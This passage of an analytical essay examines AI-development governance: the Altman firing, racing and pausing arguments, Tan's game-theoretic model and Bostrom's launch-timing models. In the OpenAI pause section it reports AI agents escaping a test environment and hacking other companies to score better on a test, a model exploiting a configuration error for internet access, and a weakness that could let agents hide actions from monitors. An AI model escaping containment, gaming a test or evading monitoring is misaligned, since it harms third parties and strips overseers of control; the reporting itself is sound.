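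Several of those involved testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. Altman denied being dishonest. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

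### Was the board acting unilaterally?

The board's dismissal of Altman was in one obvious sense not unilateral, because choosing and dismissing the chief executive is among a board's main duties. David Schizer, a non-profit governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers to testify, told the jury that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the organisation's mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). WilmerHale, which worked for the other side, also concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, though it added that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review had found that they acted in good faith, as OODA Loop (2024) reports.

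The directors also decided by majority, one of the remedies that Bostrom and his co-authors propose. Suppose that dismissing Altman was a mistake (V = −1), and that the six directors judged it independently with the usual errors. If any one of them could have dismissed him alone, the chance of the mistake would have been 65%. With at least four votes required, the chance would have been less than 1%.

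But the four directors did not judge independently. Much of their evidence came from one executive, and Sutskever had selected it to support a conclusion he had already reached. If all four would make the same error, requiring four votes protects no better than requiring one, and the chance of a mistake goes back up to 16%. Sutskever had also waited for a board that might agree with him. Someone who can choose when to hold a vote will sometimes win one that would have failed at most other times. Sutskever later called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience and said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

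About 97% of the staff signed the letter, which is the strongest evidence that the board acted against the wishes of the people it affected. They knew Altman and the company well, and many must have cared about its mission. If the relevant group is everyone at OpenAI, four people imposed a decision that almost all the others rejected.

However, the letter's 747 signatures are not 747 independent judgements that the dismissal was wrong. The board had voted on whether Altman should run OpenAI, but by Monday the staff were also deciding whether the company should survive. Sutskever told the court that he signed to try to keep it from being destroyed. The employees had not seen the board's evidence, and their jobs and any shares they held depended on the outcome. They also heard from Altman's side. McCauley testified that directors had received reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees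 to say there had been an "evil coup".

It is also doubtful that fear of AI drove the decision. During the crisis, Understanding AI assumed that the four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. WilmerHale's review found instead that the dismissal followed a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, and its new board had an interest in playing down safety concerns. But thezvi, who thinks the dismissal was justified, also argues that Altman's conduct prompted it and that his allies invented the story of a plot by safety campaigners.

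Trust and safety are hard to separate at such a company, though. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Murati told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to artificial general intelligence, and that Sutskever did not want Altman's "finger on the button". The directors probably distrusted Altman more than the technology. If so, the case is weak evidence about whether the most frightened person tends to decide, because the directors had reasons for distrust that most of the staff lacked.

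The board did not have a real veto either. Altman later said that it had the legal power to dismiss him but that "in practice it didn’t quite work", which he called a governance failure, according to California Insider. The attempt may even have backfired, as the critic of the blockade feared direct action would. Two of the directors who had tried to restrain Altman lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that their replacements did not have the same kind of safety experience. In 2024 the company broke up both her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. The failed dismissal left Altman in a stronger position than before, though nobody has shown that it caused the teams to be broken up.

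Under the principle of conformity, the directors should have sought more opinions before acting. They had a reason not to, since they believed Altman would obstruct them if he found out. That reason does not explain why they kept Murati uninformed after making her chief executive, or why they gave the staff no evidence once the decision was public. Davis's commenter had said that experts who see a hidden danger must explain it if they want others to agree. The directors asked the staff to trust them without an explanation, but the staff trusted Altman instead.

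### When dissenters are right

Interveners can argue against the principle of conformity that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Its closest parallel to an intervener in AI is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm and did not report it as real.

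These examples cannot show how often dissenters are wrong, but the essay also lists pressures on them, including loyalty to friends, prison, lawsuits, and the loss of funding or promotion. The events at OpenAI fit this description fairly well, since directors who challenged a popular chief executive were threatened with legal action and a mass walkout within days.

The original paper gives two further answers. One is to count more people, since a dissenter whose colleagues all disagree may still have the support of the wider public, and would then not be acting against the relevant majority. The other is that the principle applies only where the curse is stronger than the pressure to conform, which varies by field. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

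An intervener who appeals to history and says "dissenters are often right" gives the developer the same excuse. The paper's concession is about mavericks and visionaries who started things, and it notes that champions of scientific and technological progress have made the case for dissent especially forcefully. A founder who builds superintelligence despite widespread opposition fits that description at least as well as a director who tries to stop one. The essay's complaint that a general rule of conformity would slow progress across the board also supports the developer.

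The essay's argument about pressure gives some basis for distinguishing developers from those who try to stop them. If acting alone is valuable because so much discourages it, the defence is strongest for those who have most to lose. An employee who resigns in protest gives up a salary and perhaps a fortune in shares, whereas investors have given leading developers tens of billions of dollars to go ahead. On this test, the employee has a better claim than the founder to be a Semmelweis. But neither a regulator with the legal power to halt a launch nor a well-funded campaign with powerful allies can claim to be a lonely dissenter.

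The essay also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it accepts that caution is warranted. It argues that the dangers there are widely understood, so well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the problem. That argument does not apply to AI, because people disagree so much about the danger. One reader objected that unilateral action is good until technology becomes powerful enough that a single mistake could be irreversible. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions.

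A third reader proposed a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it separately, so a group needs members willing to argue that it is wrong. But people should still draw on many opinions before they take an important step. Under this rule, Coxon and Hubinger could warn that AI could kill everyone, and a founder could argue that it will not, without anyone's permission, but a launch or a blockade would need wider agreement.

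## The case that a race leaves no developer a real choice

Many people who build AI accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic but think stopping would achieve nothing. They expect that if one company stops, its rivals will carry on and one of them will launch anyway. The world then runs the same risk or a worse one, and the company that stopped has lost its influence over the outcome. On this forecast, which is only one possible baseline, the developers are all moving in the same direction, so a developer who stops is the one acting unilaterally.

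People in the industry already use the word this way. The employees who petitioned the American government in July 2026 said that no lab could slow down unilaterally because competition was too intense, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

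If stopping is the drastic step, the unilateralist's curse applies to it. If stopping alone would do harm and several developers each consider it, one may well stop by mistake, probably the one that worries most. Under the principle of conformity, that developer should be slower to stop.

But if a launch will happen regardless, a developer that stops seems unlikely to do much harm by stopping. "Someone else will do it" shows at most that going ahead does no extra harm. To show that stopping would be a mistake, the developer must also argue that it is safer than whoever would take its place, or that it can make the others safer by staying in the race.

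### Refusing to pause alone

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing more capable systems if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, whatever its rivals did, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense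 "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds in the old policy. The models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards that future systems would need might be impossible for any company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

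These reasons do not all support carrying on. A company that cannot tell whether its system is dangerous could pause until it finds out. If no company can stop a foreign state from stealing its most powerful model, a company that builds one to stay ahead of that state may end up supplying it. The argument about competition is more persuasive, but Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and reckless ones do not, "has not yet arisen".

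Anthropic left room for restraint by promising to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A conditional promise like this is useful if someone can check what the others are doing. But nobody slows down if every developer makes the same promise and waits for the rest to go first.

The American government makes a similar argument about China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This version is harder to answer with regulation, because an American law could hold back all of Anthropic's domestic rivals but not a Chinese company. But the argument depends on a prediction that China won't pause, and a Chinese minister could make the same prediction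 about the United States.

### Tan's model of the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan (2026) argues against the common reply that a large enough danger would make even selfish developers stop, since they would die along with everyone else.

In Tan's model, two players, which could be countries or companies, are racing to launch artificial general intelligence. The one that launches first is the leader and the other is the follower. Launching costs the leader I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a prize worth P, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whichever of them caused it. Their expected payoffs are

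Leader: q(1 − S)P − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: qSP − (1 − q)D

A player who expects the other to launch will go first if leading is better than following. To compare the two, subtract the follower's payoff from the leader's. The term for the catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves

q(1 − 2S)P − I

A player goes first whenever the prize is larger than I/(q(1 − 2S)). This threshold does not depend on D, so it is the same however bad the catastrophe would be.

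For example, suppose the prize is worth 50 and goes entirely to the winner, launching costs 9, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each player would lose 450 in a catastrophe. The leader expects to lose 9 and the follower expects to lose 45. Both would be better off if nobody launched, but each prefers losing 9 to losing 45, so each tries to go first. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the leader would expect to lose 54 and the follower 90, so going first would still be better by 36.

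With the original figures, a player in a race launches for any prize above 10, while a player with no rival would want at least 60. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because racing players in it launch even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region widens as the danger grows. If the catastrophe means a loss of 900, the lone player's threshold rises to 110, while the racing player's stays at 10. Someone who cared about both players equally would count the catastrophe twice, and would require a prize of 110 with the original figures and 210 with the larger loss.

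### Changing the payoffs

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would help, because the problem in this model lies in the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is private liability. Before launching, a developer would have to deposit money with an independent custodian, and it would lose the deposit if it launched without an independent safety certificate. The deposit has to come first because nobody could collect the money after an extinction. Only the leader pays, so this cost does not cancel. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, or 900 in the example, would raise the leader's threshold from 10 to 110, the level at which a launch is worthwhile for both players together.

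Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. The required deposit may also be smaller than his formula suggests. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time in the example, but under the scheme he describes, the leader loses the deposit for any uncertified launch. If that loss is certain, a deposit of 90 has the same effect as a liability of 900. Even so, a player who believes that losing the race means losing its independence might launch anyway and accept losing the deposit.

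The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to distribute the profits from advanced AI. If the follower were sure of about 45% of the prize in the example, the leader's threshold would again be 110. An equal split would remove any reason to go first. But it would be difficult to make the winner pay. Tan assumes that whoever launches a safe system first will dominate everyone else, and a winner that powerful could ignore the agreement.

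Tan also considers monitoring, which both remedies would need. A developer that can see its rival is far behind can spend more time on safety. But a rival that can see the leader is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### Is this the unilateralist's curse?

Tan claims to formalise the unilateralist's curse with an extension of the model in which each player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Going first then has an additional benefit, the "saviour premium", which equals the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two risks. If a player in the example puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 20%, the premium is 45. That is enough to make it launch even if the prize is worth nothing, because it expects to lose 54 by launching and 90 by letting its rival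 launch.

The players in Tan's basic model pursue their own interests and make no errors. They know the risk, agree about it and launch anyway, so telling them to distrust their own estimates would change nothing. The model therefore doesn't describe the unilateralist's curse, which requires actors who want the common good and make honest errors.

The argument also depends on the players being selfish. If both cared about everyone equally and their systems were equally safe, neither would mind which of them launched. Neither would then gain by going first, so each would hold back if there was any chance that the other would too.

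The saviour premium remains after this change. Players who care about everyone still want the safer system to come first, and each may think that its own is safer. If both think so, at least one is wrong, so an honest error can now cause harm, as in the curse. But Tan's equation does not model mistaken beliefs. It gives the same premium to a player whose system really is safer and who would reduce the risk by going first. To derive the curse from it, one would have to add a spread of mistaken beliefs and show that the player who most overrates its own safety tends to launch first.

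In the original model, a more harmful step is less likely to go ahead, but in Tan's extension, greater danger makes a player more eager to launch, as long as it trusts itself more than its rival. Tan's extension better fits a company like Anthropic, whose staff openly fear extinction and keep building.

Tan therefore describes a second way a group can end up with a launch that is bad for everyone. A developer can be both overconfident in its own safety and afraid of losing the race. Advice to be humbler may reduce the overconfidence, but it doesn't remove the fear.

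### How certain is the rival's launch?

The cancellation in Tan's model happens because he compares only leading and following. He leaves out the possibility that neither player launches, which would be worth 0 to both. He allows for that possibility when he compares the race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

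Suppose that a developer who holds back is not certain that its rival will launch. In the example, going first costs it 9, and holding back costs it 45 if the rival launches and nothing if it does not. Going first is then better only if the chance of the rival launching is above 20%. As the catastrophe gets worse, that figure rises:

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Going first is better if the chance of the rival launching is above |
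|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | −9 | −45 | 20% |
| 900 | −54 | −90 | 60% |
| 4,500 | −414 | −450 | 92% |

So the size of the catastrophe deters players unless they are sure that someone else will launch. Tan acknowledges earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if losing control would do more harm than going first would do good. He answers that they modeled the time before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate.

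Even if someone is certain to launch, the launch may come later if the leading developer stops. Tan assumes that systems become safer with more research time. Under his formula, if a launch now carries a 10% risk and the rival needs 20% longer, the risk falls to about 6%, provided that the rival spends the extra time on safety. The two terms then no longer cancel, because the rival's launch is less risky than the leader's would have been.

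In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the assumption of certainty. They discuss states, mainly the United States, and argue that racing is not even in a state's own interest. They present the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

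Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that these payoffs understate the dangers of racing, which would fall on the winner too. The winner might lose control of its own system, or a rival that expected to be dominated might start a war, possibly a nuclear one, to prevent it. They also doubt that the first state to build such a system could dominate the rest. If these considerations reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to, say, 2.5, the dilemma would disappear, because each state would do better to race only if the other raced. Trust would still be a serious obstacle, since a state would then have to be more than 80% sure of the other's restraint before holding back became the better choice.

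They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a state can influence its opponent through deterrence and offers of cooperation. A state that races makes its opponent more likely to race.

This affects the argument that a careful developer should stay in the race. Suppose a launch by the careful developer has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a launch by any rival has a 15% chance. If the careful developer competes and has a one in three chance of going first, the overall risk falls from 15% to 13.3%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds two percentage points to each risk, the overall risk is 15.3%, higher than if it had stayed out. This effect seems real, since OpenAI began partly out of fear of Google, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI.

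### Whether anyone can win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) go further and deny that the United States is in a race with China worth running. They see no finish line in AI like the Moon landing that ended the space race. A country that takes the lead gets a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival.

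Arbel and Tokson also argue that a lead in AI is hard to keep, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have stayed in few hands for decades, but those depend on factories and manufacturing experience, which are harder to copy.

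If they are right, the loser's share in Tan's model is well above zero. In the example, the leader would have no advantage in going first if the follower could count on 40% of the prize. Leaks also weaken the claim that stopping achieves nothing, because a leader that pauses also slows down the rivals copying it.

The main objection is that AI may soon improve itself, which would let a small lead grow too fast for others to catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but that is far from certain. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its human researchers, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). People still chose the research priorities, and a day of an agent's work may not be worth a day of a person's. But even a temporary burst of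 progress could be decisive if it came before rivals had time to copy it.

For that case, Arbel and Tokson argue instead that building superintelligence before anyone can align it would be "collective suicide with extra steps", so the first to do it would win nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and both arguments depend on the same disputed view of how hard alignment is.

Arbel and Tokson also think that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response. Bessent's statement is a good example, since a Chinese official who believes that America will never pause has less reason to consider pausing.

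### OpenAI slows down

One leading developer, OpenAI, did slow down in the summer of 2026 without waiting for the others. Axios reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

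On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but it continued smaller training runs to check how the models behaved. It also isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and expanded its automatic monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

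OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, but Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about two weeks after the announcement.

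The episode shows that a leading developer can withstand a short, partial pause, though the July petition might suggest otherwise. It doesn't show what would happen in a pause long enough for a rival to overtake. OpenAI also had its own reasons to slow down. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Such consequences fall on one developer and not on its rivals, which is how Tan's liability is meant to work. Tan predicts that a limited disaster will do little to slow a race unless it changes the payoffs in this way. The pause and the quick return to work are both consistent with that prediction.

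In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published a few days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", the kind of commitment to act alone that Anthropic had given up. But he left OpenAI to judge when scaling should be withheld, and said wider measures were necessary too. He believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

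Pachocki also said OpenAI was working towards AI that improves itself because he thought this was the only way to remain at the frontier of research. Yet he did not think that greatly accelerating such work was the right choice for researchers collectively. That is close to an admission that OpenAI is in the kind of trap Tan describes. His best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, since its remedy for powerful AI is to build more of it.

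OpenAI paused again within weeks. It stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred. Three weeks later the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

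## The case that holding back is itself the gamble

Others defend developers by arguing that the world could stop building superintelligence but that stopping would not be safe. People are already dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, so a decision not to build one could also lead to deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, has developed this argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks which launch date would be best for people alive today and finds that it is often an early one, even when the risk of extinction is high.

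The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the point more crudely in an October 2023 manifesto. Fortune (2023) reports that he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune's writer asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and raised the question of the lives that AI might end. Here Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause, whereas Bostrom weighs them against the deaths that a launch might cause.

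### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom objects that this comparison assumes that not building it is safe. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and other new technologies also endanger humanity. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within some decades.

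He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up over the months. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will bring many years of better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the size of each risk, the quality of life afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

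### The simplest model

Bostrom first compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today will live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

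(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33%, still more than three times Hubinger's minimum of 10%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom's later models usually discount future years by 3% a year. At that rate, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18.2 years and 1,400 are worth about 32.6, so the limit in the simple model falls to 44%.

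The argument also depends on everyone receiving the treatment. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get it. In that case the average person's life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and a launch would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in 80,000.

### How long to wait

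Developers can delay a launch instead of abandoning it. Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk of launching by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of launching by more than the risk of dying in the meantime.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds only about 1.25 points and is clearly better. Each further year removes less risk, and after 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%. Another year would then remove 1.9 points and add about 2, so launching becomes the better choice. By then about a fifth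 of the original population has died, but average life expectancy, measured from the start, is about 910 years, compared with 700 for a launch today.

In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. For a reduction of 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, or immediately if it is already lower.

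| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or if it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the risk of extinction is 50% and progress cuts it by only 1% a year, launching immediately is the best choice in the model, because a year's delay would lower the risk by just half a percentage point.

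Bostrom then adds complications and finds that they do not overturn the general pattern. This holds when safety research makes reasonable progress. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model and 11.3 years with the 3% discount. It is 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and 8.4 years if people also value each extra year less the longer they live. But when the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is zero in the basic model, 29 years with the discount, zero again when better life after the launch is added, and 4.4 years with all three changes. Since nobody knows how fast alignment research will reduce the risk, the models do not give a firm launch date.

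### Building fast and pausing late

Safety research may also speed up once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the time it takes to build a system capable of general intelligence from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. During the pause, researchers could test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

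In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years but only to about 8% after five more, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system were ten years away but developers could build it immediately, the best plan for the same starting risk, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

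The safety case for hurrying depends on the rates of progress assumed in these scenarios. If research went no faster on the finished system than before it existed, finishing it early would bring no extra safety.

The advice also depends on someone being able to pause at the end. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, which he calls "unilaterally burning lead". Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up, whereas he fears that a badly run moratorium could do more harm than good. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. That might cover the shortest pauses in his scenarios, but not one of 1.3 years. A developer can hurry alone but may need its rivals' cooperation to pause for long enough.

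### What the models leave out

Bostrom deliberately takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, and the loss of later generations does not make it worse. The choice is striking because his earlier work stressed those generations. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even a very long delay in technological progress could be right if it made extinction less likely.

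Giving future generations even a little weight makes the best wait before launch much longer. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt its basic model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The extra delay would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect about a thousand more years of life.

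Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation. Death is the worst outcome in his models, but another reader objected that a launch could also leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the system, a danger familiar from history.

Better medicine might also arrive without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would make waiting much less harmful. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk was minimal. A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason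 to pause as late as possible.

He writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". On LessWrong he said that the person-affecting view was not the one he would endorse overall, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and so was worth examining separately. But in the paper's conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations do not count.

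### What people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the passage limiting the scope of Bostrom's paper a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies readers may draw from his work, even though Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave the one about future generations for later.

Häggström mainly objects that the models measure people's welfare and largely leave out their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the models could say that people who would refuse are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and finds it unacceptable when pursuing a longer life may carry a 95% chance that everyone dies.

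He gives no survey evidence for his guess about the average person. One LessWrong reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But someone can think extinction is not uniquely bad and still refuse to risk their life for a longer one, so the study does not settle the question either.

Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He had argued in the paper that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better. But he said the wish for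 the world not to end belonged to the analysis of extinction that he had set aside. For anyone who holds that wish strongly, his models therefore leave out one of the main reasons to wait.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 more years of life, above the 40 expected without a launch. The launch would therefore be worthwhile under the simple model, although most people would find the bargain monstrous.

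The reader went further and argued that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than this bargain, in which 97% of people are certain to die. The two are equal in the model, but after the bargain the survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should therefore prefer the bargain.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable. He also saw two moral differences between the cases. The bargain would leave people with extremely unequal lives, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors. Killing people may also be different from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the numbers are the same.

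The first part of this reply is a fair account of the simple model, but the reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. The distinction between killing and allowing also doesn't help a developer much, because a company that launches a superintelligence is taking the step that could kill everyone, while a government that declines to ban it may be allowing progress to continue.

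### Who decides for the patient?

In ordinary surgery, the patient who bears the risk usually decides whether to take it. Kulveit complained that Bostrom's analysis seemed to leave the decision about AI to a social planner. Bostrom answered that a study of the options can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He expected that the actual decision process would probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

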